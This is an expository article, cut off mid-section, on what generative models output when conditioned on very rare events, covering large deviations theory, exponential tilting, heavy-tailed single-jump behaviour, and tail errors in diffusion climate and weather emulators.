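# What generative models output when conditioned on very low-probability events

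## What does it mean to condition a generative model on a rare event?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it was trained on. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over all its possible outputs, and each output is a random draw from it. Conditioning the model means asking only for outputs with a chosen property, such as being a poem without the letter e or a proof that an automatic checker accepts. The set of all outputs with that property is an event, E, and its total probability under the unconditioned model is p(E). The event is rare when p(E) is very small, as it often is.

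In *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs*, Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025) built an emulator, a fast statistical stand-in for a physical climate simulation. It takes a level of global warming and a month of the year, and returns world maps of that month's average temperature, rainfall, humidity and wind. In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) used this emulator to generate extremely hot Julys in the Pacific Northwest, in a world 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. An ordinary July from the emulator is then about 2.6°C above the region's pre-industrial average, and their highest threshold was 7.1°C above it. When they drew nine million Julys without steering the emulator towards heat, about 90 exceeded that threshold, or about 1 in 100,000.

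A correct method responds to such a request with maps that vary as those 90 do, with the same spread of humidity in the region and of temperatures elsewhere on the globe. Correctness depends on the whole distribution of maps, so one convincing map of extreme heat in the Northwest can't establish that a method is correct.

### How the models define a distribution

A language model builds text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the text so far. The sampler draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Anyone with access to the network can compute this product by running the network on each prefix of the text, as *Integral Probability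 Boundaries* (2026) does to compare two versions of a model. The product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If each of a hundred tokens has a probability of one half, the text has a probability of about 10^-30. Nearly every individual long text is therefore improbable, so "rare" has to refer to the total probability of a set of texts.

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. During training, developers add random noise of varying strength to real images or maps and train a network to recover the clean original. The network cannot do this exactly, so minimising its squared error leads it to return the average of all the originals that could lie behind the noisy version. This average is enough to calculate the score function, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noised data and gives the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable fastest.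 Tweedie's formula, on which Bouabid and colleagues rely, gives the score as the network's estimate minus the noisy input, divided by the variance of the noise. For example, if the data are single numbers that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise also has variance 1, and the noisy value is 2, then the best estimate of the original is 1 and the score is (1 − 2)/1 = −1, which points back towards the centre. To generate an image, the sampler draws noise, then repeatedly takes a small step along the score and lowers the noise level. Coarse structure appears first and fine detail last, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes.

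### The conditional distribution and its distance from the original

Conditioning on E means discarding every output outside E and scaling up the rest until their probabilities sum to one:

p(x | E) = p(x) / p(E) if x is in E, and 0 otherwise.

For images and maps, p(x) is a density, but the formula is the same. Suppose a toy emulator has four possible outputs, and E is the event "a hot July", with p(E) = 0.001.

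| Output | Unconditioned probability | Probability given a hot July |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary July | 0.999 | 0 |
| Hot and dry | 0.0008 | 0.80 |
| Hot and humid | 0.00015 | 0.15 |
| Hot and stormy | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

A hot, dry July is 16 times as likely as a hot, stormy one, both before and after conditioning on a hot July. A sampler that returned only hot, dry Julys would meet the condition every time but would still be wrong, because one hot July in five should be humid or stormy.

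The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions q and p it is the average, over draws from q, of the logarithm of the ratio between them:

KL(q || p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ).

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Now put the conditional distribution in place of q. Every output it can produce lies in E, and for each of them the ratio p(x | E)/p(x) is 1/p(E). The average of a constant is that constant, so

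KL(p(· | E) || p) = log( 1/p(E) ) = −log p(E).

For the toy emulator this is log 1000, about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For p(E) = 0.00001, the July at 7.1 K, it is about 11.5 nats, or 16.6 bits. The reverse divergence, KL(p || p(· | E)), is infinite because p gives some probability to outputs that the conditional distribution rules out.

Only p(E) enters the result. A one-in-100,000 heatwave and a one-in-100,000 string of gibberish lie equally far from the ordinary output of their respective models. The distance is also the smallest that any distribution confined to E can have. For any such q,

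KL(q || p) = −log p(E) + KL(q || p(· | E)),

and the last term vanishes only when q is the conditional itself. The sampler that returns only hot, dry Julys comes out at 7.1 nats against 6.9. Blanke, Shamekh and colleagues (2025), in *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling*, prove this minimum property for continuous data. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use the same property to choose a training target for language models that write proofs in Lean, a system that checks proofs automatically. Their target keeps the proofs that Lean accepts, in the proportions in which the original model wrote them. This is a good reason to take p(x | E) as the default meaning of a request: it grants the condition and otherwise disturbs the model as little as possible.

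### Ways of conditioning in use

The simplest method is filtering, which means drawing outputs from the model and keeping only those in E. The kept outputs follow p(x | E) exactly. As Kruszewski and colleagues note, the acceptance rate is p(E), so if E has a probability of one in 100,000, each kept sample takes 100,000 draws on average.

With language models, developers can instead mask forbidden tokens. At each step, the sampler sets the probability of every token that would break the rule to zero, rescales the other probabilities and draws a token. The text obeys the rule as it grows, so the sampler doesn't have to discard any drafts. But the mask doesn't account for how likely each permitted token is to lead to a permitted ending, so the relative probabilities of finished texts can differ from those in the model's true conditional distribution.

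Guidance, the common method for diffusion models, adds an extra push at each denoising step. It rests on Bayes' rule, by which the score given a condition y splits into two parts:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x).

The model already supplies the first part. In classifier guidance, a separate classifier trained on noisy data supplies the second. Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, use a cyclone classifier in this way to generate weather with a tropical cyclone over Miami. Classifier-free guidance does without the classifier. The model computes one score with the label and one without, and the sampler follows

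(1 + w) × conditional score − w × unconditional score,

where w is the guidance strength and w = 0 is ordinary conditional sampling. The push does not come with the guarantees of a filter. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, prove that it fails to sample the distribution it was meant to sample, and Blanke and colleagues prove that smooth penalties of this kind cannot keep every sample inside E.

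The condition can also be an input to the network, such as a class label, a text prompt or, in the climate emulator, the level of global warming. The developers pair each training example with its condition, and the network learns a separate distribution for each value of the condition.

Finally, a user can generate many candidates and select among them with a scorer, which can be a classifier, a reward model or a human judge. If the user keeps the candidates that meet a fixed threshold, the event is that the scorer approves the candidate. Keeping the best of a batch is slightly different, because the threshold then depends on the other candidates.

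An input and a filter are easy to confuse because the same words can serve as either. The request for a 7.1 K July contains one of each. "A world 1.5 K warmer" is an input. Bouabid and colleagues trained the emulator on simulations ranging from a pre-industrial climate to a very high emissions scenario, and they expect no skill outside that range. The emulator has no input for "at least 7.1 K over the Northwest", but a filter can apply this condition by averaging the finished map over the region and checking whether the result is at least 7.1 K. Filtering requires no training and is exact for whatever distribution the emulator has. Classifier-free guidance conditions through an input, since, as *High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2026) notes, it requires a model trained with the desired conditioning information.

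Prompting a language model conditions it exactly on the event that the text begins with the prompt's words. The user usually wants to condition on a different event, that the text has the property those words describe. Whether the two agree depends on what followed such words in training. If the training data contained nothing like the prompt, the network still returns a probability for every next token, but no training example has fixed what those probabilities should be.

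### Three gaps between request and sample

Samples can be wrong when the model conditional, which is p(x | E) for the trained model, differs from the data conditional, which is the distribution of real data given that E holds. The emulator's training data come from a climate simulation, so its samples can differ from the real atmosphere both because the simulation is inaccurate and because the emulator doesn't match the simulation. The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave shows how large such mismatches can be. McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, recount that a standard statistical fit to records through 2020 had given the event a probability of zero. Their own count in a large set of climate simulations put the most extreme local temperatures at about one in 100,000 years. The statistical fit has no conditional distribution for the event,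 since computing one would require dividing by zero. Diffusion emulators do better, but *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (2026) still reports difficulty in learning the upper tail of extreme rainfall.

Conditioning does not correct this kind of error. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proves that when all real data satisfy a constraint, imposing it on a model reduces the KL divergence from the data to the model by exactly −log p(E). The data conditional satisfies the constraint by definition, so filtering the emulator for 7.1 K Julys brings it 11.5 nats closer to that conditional but leaves any wrong proportions among the hot Julys unchanged.

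The sampled distribution, meaning what the procedure returns, can also differ from the model conditional. It may be narrower or lie somewhere else. Filtering does not cause this difference, but guidance and masking can. For example, counting the cyclones over Miami among guided samples would grossly overstate their frequency, so Manshausen and colleagues multiply each sample by an importance weight, the ratio of its probability without guidance to its probability with it. A diffusion model also needs a definition of p, because the sampler takes a finite number of steps and never follows the score perfectly. Subedi and colleagues define p as the distribution that the unguided sampler produces, errors included, and measure their steered samples against it.

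The specified event can also differ from the intended one. Subedi and colleagues chose their region to match the 2021 heatwave, but the emulator produces only monthly averages. The heatwave lasted days, and McKinnon and Simpson found that stations most often recorded their highest temperatures on 29 and 30 June, so a July average would have missed its peak. Even a sampler with no other fault, conditioned on a July average of at least 7.1 K, returns very hot months that may or may not contain a similar heatwave. The same problem arises when the event is defined by a score. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) separates the reward model, which scores answers, from the verifier, which checks whether they are correct, and treats the score as a proxy that may be noisy or miscalibrated. Conditioning on a high score then yields some wrong answers, and a more exact sampler would still return them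 in proportion to their probability under the conditional distribution.

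## What does probability theory say the samples should look like?

The formula p(x | E) = p(x) / p(E) determines the relative probabilities of the outputs inside a rare event, but it gives little idea of what a typical output looks like. Large deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies very unlikely outcomes, provides much of that description. Its main principle is that when a rare event happens, it nearly always happens in the most likely of the ways it could.

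Suppose an event can happen in two ways, one with probability one in a million and the other with probability one in a billion. Of every 1,001 cases in which the event happens, about 1,000 will happen the first way. This split depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, however small both are. In many problems, the probabilities shrink exponentially at different rates as the problem gets larger, so the most likely way soon accounts for almost all cases.

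### Cramér's theorem and Sanov's theorem

Take n independent draws from one distribution, such as n rolls of a fair die, and ask for an average of at least a, where a is above the expected value. Let Λ(t) = log E[exp(tX)], where E[·] denotes the expected value, and suppose this is finite for every t. Cramér's theorem says that as n grows,

(1/n) log P(average ≥ a) → −I(a), where I(a) is the largest value of ta − Λ(t) over all t.

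The probability falls roughly as e^(−n·I(a)). For a fair die and an average of 4.5, I(a) is about 0.178, so each extra roll multiplies the probability by about 0.84. With 100 rolls, the exponential factor is about 2 in 100 million. The true probability is about twelve times smaller, because the theorem gives only the exponential rate and leaves out factors that change more slowly with n.

Sanov's theorem deals with the whole list of shares, meaning the fraction of rolls that landed on each face. For a convex set A of such lists, Cator and Ferrari (2025), in *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables*, give it as

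(1/n) log P(shares in A) → −min KL(q || p), with the minimum taken over all q in A.

The proof relies mostly on counting. Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes*, recall that n rolls of a k-sided die can produce at most (n + 1)^k lists of shares. Any list q has probability at most e^(−n·KL(q || p)) and at least that bound divided by (n + 1)^k. The number of lists grows only as a power of n while their probabilities fall exponentially, so the lists closest to p account for nearly all of the total probability.

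The two theorems give the same number for the die. The smallest KL divergence from the fair die among all lists of shares that average 4.5 is again 0.178.

### Exponential tilting and the die

The closest list has a simple form:

p*(x) = p(x) e^(λx) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is an exponentially tilted distribution, and λ is the tilt. According to the Gibbs conditioning principle, if many independent draws have a rare average, each draw behaves approximately as if it came from p*, with λ chosen so that the mean of p* equals that average.

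Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, prove this for a fair die with any number of faces. They first show that if a die, fair or loaded, has an expected roll equal to the required average, conditioning on that average has a vanishing effect on the probabilities of any single roll as the number of rolls grows. They then apply the tilt to the fair die. This multiplies the probability of a sequence of rolls by a factor that depends only on the number of rolls and their sum, so sequences with the same sum keep their relative probabilities. The fair die and the tilted die therefore have the same conditional distribution given the sum. Since the tilted die's expected roll is the required average, each roll of the fair die, conditioned on that average, approximately follows the tilted probabilities.

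To find the tilt for an average of 4.5, give face k the weight e^(λk) and solve

Σ k e^(λk) / Σ e^(λk) = 4.5.

λ has no simple formula, but we can find it by trial and error because the average rises steadily with λ. The average is 3.5 when λ is 0, 4.33 when λ is 0.3 and 4.77 when λ is 0.5. The solution is about 0.371, which makes each face 1.449 times as likely as the next lower number.

| Face | Fair die | Weight e^(0.371k) | Probability given an average of 4.5 |
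|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 1.45 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 2.10 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 3.04 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 4.41 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 6.39 | 0.240 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 9.27 | 0.347 |

Other sets of probabilities also average 4.5. *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021) gives a formula for one that rises linearly from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six. Its KL divergence from the fair die is 0.196, against 0.178 for the tilted set. Because of this small difference, a fair die rolled 1,000 times is tens of millions of times as likely to produce the tilted shares as the linear ones. *A Conditional Law of Large Numbers* (Vasicek, 1980) proves that, given the average, the observed shares over the whole sequence converge to the tilted probabilities.

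The rolls are not quite independent once the sum is fixed, because a six on one roll leaves a smaller total for the others. Polson and Zantedeschi show that, given the share of rolls landing on each face, any m of the n rolls behave like draws without replacement. The probability of any event about those m rolls therefore differs by at most m(m − 1)/(2n) from its value under independent draws with the same shares. For two rolls out of 100, the difference is at most 0.01.

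The samples can also vary a great deal. About 3 × 10^68 different sequences of 100 rolls of a fair die add up to exactly 450, and all of them are equally likely.

A typical sample can look quite unlike the most probable one. Van Campenhout and Cover also consider standard normal draws, which follow the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If a large number of them average 2, each behaves like a normal draw with mean 2 and a variance still about 1. The list with the highest probability density is 2 repeated throughout, but the values in a faithful sample almost always scatter around 2 about as widely as ordinary draws scatter around 0.

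All this depends on there being a single closest distribution. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) gives the principle for convex sets, such as all distributions with a mean of at least 4.5, where the closest one is unique. The event "an average of at least 4.5 or at most 2.5" has two closest distributions. By symmetry, half of the sequences that satisfy it have high averages and half have low ones, so a faithful sampler has to return both kinds.

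### Just past the threshold

A single standard normal draw exceeds 4 about once in 31,600 times. Given that it does, its mean is the density at 4 divided by the probability of exceeding 4:

0.0001338 / 0.00003167 ≈ 4.23.

Half of such draws lie below about 4.16 and fewer than one in a hundred exceed 5, because the bell curve falls so steeply there. The density at 4 + s is e^(−4s − s²/2) times the density at 4, so it drops by a factor of more than eight between 4 and 4.5. At higher thresholds the fall is steeper and draws exceed the threshold by less. Above a threshold of 8, the mean is about 8.12.

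Sums behave similarly. Among sequences of 100 rolls of a fair die that total at least 450, the average total is only about 452. Van Campenhout and Cover review a general theorem of this kind by the mathematical physicist Oscar Lanford. Suppose the average must fall in an interval above its expected value. As the number of draws grows, the distribution of each draw approaches the tilted distribution whose mean is the interval's lower end, regardless of the upper end.

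A faithful sample of an extreme event therefore usually exceeds the event's threshold only slightly. For example, if the climate emulator's July temperatures over the Northwest followed a bell curve, the 1-in-100,000 Julys above 7.1°C would average about 7.3°C. A steering method that mostly returned Julys of 9°C would not be faithful to the model's conditional distribution. It is easy to check how far samples exceed the threshold, although the right amount depends on the shape of the tail.

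### When one huge term makes the sum

Exponential tilting requires Z to be finite, but for heavy-tailed distributions E[exp(sX)] is infinite for every s > 0, so no positive tilt works. One example is the Pareto distribution, a power law often used to model wealth and insurance losses. Its tail shrinks more slowly than any rising exponential grows, so the integral of their product diverges.

For a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, called subexponential, a very high sum usually comes from one very large draw, a result known as the principle of the single big jump. Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*, prove that when the sum exceeds a very high level x, all the draws except the largest look like ordinary, unconditioned draws. The largest looks like a single draw conditioned to exceed x by itself, and it is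 equally likely to be in any position. If an insurer with heavy-tailed claims has a ruinous year, the cause is probably one enormous claim, and the rest are probably ordinary.

The difference between the two regimes appears with just two draws. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (Lehtomaa, 2015) studies how two independent draws from the same distribution split a large fixed sum. The table covers three cases: standard normal draws, exponential draws with any mean, and Pareto draws with a minimum of 1 and a density proportional to x^(−3).

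| Distribution | Fixed sum | How the draws share it | Chance that one has over 90% of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | Nearly equally, each about 5 ± 0.7 | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| Exponential | Any | Every split equally likely | 20% |
| Pareto | 100 | One takes nearly everything | 98% |

The joint density of the two draws explains all three rows. For normal draws, it is proportional to e^(−(a² + b²)/2). Since 5² + 5² is half of 10² + 0², the equal split is e^25 times as probable as the lopsided one. For exponential draws, the density depends only on a + b, which is fixed, so every split is equally probable. For the Pareto draws, it is proportional to (ab)^(−3). Since 99 × 1 is much less than 50 × 50, the lopsided split is about 16,000 times as probable as the equal one.

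Lehtomaa finds that the way two draws split a large sum depends more on the curvature of the log density than on the heaviness of the tail. A density proportional to e^(−x−√x) is light-tailed but still gives one big jump, while e^(−x+√x), which has a heavier tail, gives an equal split. The number of draws also matters. Two exponential draws may divide their sum in any proportion, but Van Campenhout and Cover show that when many exponential draws have an average of α, each is approximately exponential with mean α, so none of them dominates.

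Heavy tails also break the rule that samples are only just extreme enough. In Armendáriz and Loulakis's theorem, when the tail falls like x^(−2), the largest term has a one-in-four chance of exceeding twice the threshold, however high the threshold is. The overshoot grows with the threshold, whereas for the normal distribution it shrinks. Between the two regimes lies a mixed one. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (2023) identifies conditions under which a large sum is sometimes a joint effect of all the terms and sometimes the work of one, each with a definite probability. (The same mathematics applies when a scorer's errors have heavy tails, since one huge error can then be the least unlikely route to a high score.)

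### Exact numerical conditions

So far E has mostly had a positive probability. But a continuous quantity takes any exact value with probability zero, so if a request specifies a July anomaly of exactly 7.1°C, p(x)/p(E) divides by zero. The usual remedy is to condition on a narrow window around the value and let the window shrink, though the result can depend on the window's shape.

The classic example, known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, is a point chosen uniformly on a sphere, given that it lies on a particular great circle. If we treat the circle as the equator and shrink a band of latitudes around it, the point is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. If we instead treat it as a circle through the poles and shrink a wedge of longitudes around it, the point is more likely to be far from the poles, because the wedge is widest halfway between them.

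*A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) gives an example in which two numbers must be equal, which can be expressed as a difference of 0 or a ratio of 1. If the numbers are independent exponential draws with mean 1, a shrinking window around a difference of 0 gives a common value that averages 0.5. A shrinking window around a ratio of 1 gives an average of 1, because a fixed percentage tolerance is wider in absolute terms when the numbers are large. A request for an image whose left half exactly mirrors its right half has the same ambiguity, and a percentage tolerance favours brighter images than an absolute one does.

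Mathematicians disagree about how much of a problem this is. Bungert and Wacker (2020), in *The lion in the attic*, note that almost any distribution can serve as the conditional on such an event, and they propose a canonical choice based on the geometry of the space. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) holds that the paradox arises only for a bare event and disappears when the condition is "the variable Y takes the value y", because the variable determines the windows. That is true, but the user still has to choose whether Y is the difference or the ratio. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Borel demanded that anyone who conditions on a measurement explain how to carry it out, realistically enough to give events of positive probability. This is the most useful advice for generative models. A request for an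 exact value should state the quantity and the tolerance, and a request for "at least 7.1°C" avoids the problem.

With discrete outputs, such as text, every possible output has a positive probability, so the paradox does not arise. Conditioning on an exact value can still have odd effects, though. Van Campenhout and Cover describe draws that can only be 0, π or 5. Because π is irrational, the draws can average exactly π only if every draw is π. If the average only has to be very close to π, many mixtures of the three values are possible once there are enough draws.

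### What carries over to text and images

The theorems about sums assume independent draws from a known distribution, with the number of draws tending to infinity. Text and images consist of a finite number of dependent draws from a distribution that is only partly known.

The words of a text depend on one another. If letters were independent, the least unlikely page on which a fifth of the letters are z would have the extra z's spread evenly through it. In a language model's distribution, it may well be a comic strip in which somebody is snoring. The principle still holds, but tilting each letter's probabilities separately would not find that page. Dependence can also rule out the single big jump. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) gives the example of two heavy-tailed quantities that are always equal, so both must be large together.

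The Gibbs principle extends to some kinds of dependent draws. Cator and Ferrari cite versions for Markov chains, in which each draw depends only on the current state, and for physical systems whose particles interact in pairs. A language model with a fixed context window is formally a Markov chain too, but its state is everything in the window. No text is long enough to visit more than a tiny fraction of the possible states, so it never reaches the limit that the principle describes. A single image is not a long series of repeated draws either, and most requests (such as "a cat in a spacesuit") don't concern an average.

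The dice problem shows the risk of assuming that the distribution is known. When the physicist E. T. Jaynes posed it in lectures at Brandeis in 1962, he did not say that the die was fair. *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) shows that if every possible loading of the die is equally plausible beforehand, Bayesian updating on an average of 4.5 gives a six a probability of 0.342, with a standard deviation of 0.196. This is close to Jaynes's answer of 0.347, but the two approaches differ more over two rolls. The Bayesian probability of two sixes is about 0.155, whereas independent rolls would give 0.117, because one six is evidence that the die favours sixes.

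A generative model's distribution is known in the sense that the model conditional is defined by the model's own probabilities. The data conditional is not known in this way, and trained models often approximate the data poorly in the tails. Even the model's own distribution can resemble a bag of different dice, because its training data came from many sources. Polson and Zantedeschi analyse this case and find that conditioning tilts the draws from each source and shifts probability towards the sources that satisfy the condition more easily.

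The shift can be large enough to determine what nearly all the samples look like. Suppose one die in a million in a bag has only fours and fives on its faces, in equal numbers, and the rest are fair. Someone picks a die, rolls it 100 times and gets a total of exactly 450. The odds are then more than 160 to 1 that it was the odd die, so a faithful sample of the rolls is nearly always a string of fours and fives and doesn't show the tilted shares in the table. Similarly, a small, unusual part of a language model's training data can account for most of the faithful samples of a rare event, even if it accounts for almost none of the model's ordinary output.

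One result needs none of the three assumptions. Suppose a feature s of the output decides whether it belongs to E, as the regional average decides whether a July counts as hot enough. Then

p(x | E) = Σ p(s | E) p(x | s),

with the sum taken over the values of s (an integral if s is continuous). Conditioning changes the probabilities of the feature, and the rest of the output follows its usual distribution given that feature. A faithful July at 7.2°C is a random draw from all the emulator's Julys at 7.2°C, with their full range of rainfall, wind and weather on other continents. Features that are independent of s keep exactly the distribution they had before. Features correlated with it shift, so humidity in the Northwest may change although the request never mentioned it. A faithful sample can thus be as diverse as the model allows, and ordinary in every respect that the event leaves free.

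## Does a trained model know what its rare events look like?

A model can match its training data closely overall and still be wrong about nearly everything in a rare event. Conditioning on an event E divides the probability of every outcome in E by p(E), so when p(E) is small, it greatly enlarges the model's errors in those probabilities.

### How conditioning magnifies an error

Write d for the distribution of real data and p for the model. The total-variation distance between them, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outputs. For a set A inside E, the difference between the two conditional probabilities has two parts:

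d(A)/d(E) − p(A)/p(E) = [d(A) − p(A)] / p(E) + [d(A)/d(E)] × [p(E) − d(E)] / p(E).

The first part comes from the model's error about A and the second from its error about E as a whole. Neither error can exceed ε, and d(A)/d(E) is at most 1, so the difference is at most 2ε/p(E). To keep this bound below 0.1 for a one-in-100,000 event, ε must be below one in two million.

Suppose a model is perfect except that it assigns 0.1% of its probability to spurious outputs, ones that never occur in reality, and all of them fall within an event whose true probability is 0.01%. A million draws contain about 1,000 spurious outputs and 100 genuine examples of the event. A filter for the event keeps all 1,100, so about 91% of the model's conditional samples are spurious, compared with about one in a thousand of its ordinary samples.

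Here the bound 2ε/p(E) is 1.8, which is uninformative because a total-variation distance never exceeds 1. A more careful argument removes the factor of 2 and divides ε by the larger of p(E) and d(E). The resulting bound is 0.001/0.0011, or 0.91, which is exactly the error in the example.

The location of the errors matters as much as their size. If spurious outputs were as common within the event as elsewhere, only one conditional sample in a thousand would be spurious. But a model's mistakes are likely to be strange, so a request for something strange is more likely to return one. Sampling exactly from the model's tail does not remove these mistakes.

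### Why training leaves errors in rare regions

Language models learn by minimising the average next-token loss, which is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Added up over a text, these losses make −log p(x). Averaged over texts from d, the sum exceeds its lowest possible value by KL(d || p), which splits into three terms:

KL(d || p) = KL(in E or not) + d(E) × KL(d(· | E) || p(· | E)) + (1 − d(E)) × KL(d(· | not E) || p(· | not E)).

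The first term compares only the two probabilities d(E) and p(E). Only the second term matters for a rare request, and it is weighted by d(E). If the model's conditional distribution for a one-in-100,000 event is off by 10 nats, the loss rises by 0.0001 nats per text. The model with 91% spurious samples also has a low loss, only 0.001 nats per text above the minimum, because real texts never include its spurious outputs and it gives each real text 99.9% of the correct probability.

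With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, this weighting would do no harm, because the loss reaches its minimum only when p equals d. But a finite training set may contain no example of the event. A one-in-100,000 event appears an average of 0.25 times in 25,000 examples.

The training loss of a diffusion model has the same weighting. Score matching minimises

½ E[ ‖estimated score at x − ∇ log d(x)‖² ],

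where the average runs over the data. Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* that a low-density region often contains no training samples, so the loss has too little evidence to fix the score there. In their toy example, the estimated score was reliable only close to the peaks of the density. Noise helps, because it scatters ordinary examples into emptier regions and gives the network a rough direction back from them. At the low noise levels where fine detail forms, however, the only training examples near a rare output are rare themselves. (Strong guidance can push samples into these badly learned regions.)

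*Simulation-based Inference via Langevin Dynamics with Score Matching* (2025) measures the effect in a problem that amounts to tossing a biased coin 100 times. A network learns the score from simulated tosses, in which the bias is usually near one half. Its error is substantially higher for biases that are rare in the simulations.

Simple extrapolation does not solve the problem in general. *Learning the score under shape constraints* (2025) considers log-concave densities, a family of single-peaked curves that includes the bell curve. It proves that every estimation method has a worst-case score error over this family that stays above a fixed positive level, however large the sample. Extending the estimate beyond the data as a constant or a straight line does not help, because the true score can diverge in a way that no straight line follows. The error is guaranteed to shrink with more data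 only if there is a limit on how fast the score grows towards the tails.

### How far into the tail diffusion models are accurate

In *Radial Tail Repair*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) trained standard diffusion models on 25,000 examples from each of several heavy-tailed datasets. Two datasets were synthetic, so the researchers could draw five million fresh samples for comparison. These had 150 dimensions and power-law tails. The others contained wildfire sizes and hourly rainfall at 150 American cities.

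On the synthetic data, the models were reasonably accurate up to the level that only one value in 10,000 exceeds. Above that threshold, they produced too few extreme values, and the shortfall grew as the threshold rose. Each coordinate passes the one-in-10,000 threshold only two or three times in 25,000 training examples, so the models became inaccurate roughly where the training examples ran out. The rainfall models also produced too few extremes.

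One possible remedy is to replace the usual bell-curve noise with heavy-tailed noise. Cherkaoui and colleagues tested two such models against controls whose network parameters were all set to zero, so that only the noise and the sampler shaped the output. On the synthetic data, one of the trained models had almost the same far tail as its control. It produced plausible numbers of extreme values but had learned little about what they look like. On the wildfire data, where each example is a single number, both models learned something about the tail. This suggests that 25,000 examples were too few for the 150 dimensions of the synthetic data.

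Their own method, Radial Tail Repair, leaves the trained model alone and moves its extreme outputs afterwards. It describes each output by a radius, which is its distance from zero, and a direction. For a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, radius and direction become independent far from zero, and the radius follows a power law:

P(radius > r) ≈ π (r/u)^(−α) for r above a threshold u,

where π is the probability of exceeding u. The method chooses u by testing where the independence begins, then estimates π and α from 5,000 real and 5,000 generated samples. It moves a generated radius r to the radius that real data exceed equally often:

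new radius = u × (π_real / π_model)^(1/α_real) × (r/u)^(α_model/α_real).

For example, suppose u is 10 and the model and the real data have the same π, but α is 3 for the model and 2 for the real data. A generated point at radius 40 then moves to radius 80, because one in 64 of the model's points beyond 10 lies beyond 40, and one in 64 of the real points beyond 10 lies beyond 80. The method only moves points outwards and leaves everything below u unchanged.

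The correction consistently reduced the error in the number of extreme values on the synthetic and rainfall data, whether for single coordinates, the radius or the largest coordinate. A measure of overall fit generally changed much less. On the wildfire data, the correction produced too many huge fires because the true tail is only approximately a power law. These results come from one trial per dataset, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

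The correction also leaves the model's directions unchanged, even where they are wrong. For rainfall, the direction is how the rain is divided among the cities. A corrected sample can therefore have a realistic amount of rain in an unrealistic combination of cities, and someone who filters for extreme rain would get many such samples.

### When the rare condition is an input

Examples are also scarce when the condition is an input to the network. In *Beyond Linear Diffusions*, Dharmakeerthi, Wong and colleagues (2025) study models that generate Y given X = x, where x is rare. They show that the KL divergence from the true conditional to the generated one is at most on the order of the squared score error, averaged over the true conditional and summed over the noise levels. Few training pairs lie near a rare x, so the error there will be large unless the function the network must learn is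 simple enough for a few examples to determine it.

Their method makes the function simpler. It first rescales both variables to a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with exponential tails. It then relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, which holds for many pairs of variables when X is very large:

Y ≈ a(X) + b(X) × Z,

where the distribution of Z no longer depends on X. The functions a and b have simple forms, so a small number of extreme examples is enough to fit them.

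The diffusion model learns Z instead of Y. Ordinarily, noising turns the data's distribution into a bell curve, and the network has to learn to reverse a large change. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues instead choose a noising process that ends near the distribution Z already has in the tail. For extreme x, noising then barely changes the distribution of Z, so the function the network has to learn is close to zero.

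In one test, X and Y were normal with a correlation of 0.4. A standard diffusion model failed to capture the distribution of Y at extreme values of X, while the new method matched it almost perfectly. In another, Y was 10/X plus Laplace noise, and the standard model was already poor at the 90th percentile of X. Ending the noising process at a Laplace distribution fixed most of this without transforming the data. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues also report better results on financial data. The improvement comes from an assumption about how Y behaves when X is extreme, and the method has no safeguard if that assumption is false.

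### Storms stronger than any in training

Researchers can test a weather model directly by removing the strongest storms from its training data and checking whether it can still forecast them. Climate scientists call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but too rare to appear in the historical record.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, from scratch on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. They first removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which excluded roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained a control version after removing the same number of samples, none of which contained strong cyclones. The test set contained 20 cyclones whose pressure fell below 970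 hPa, or about Category 5.

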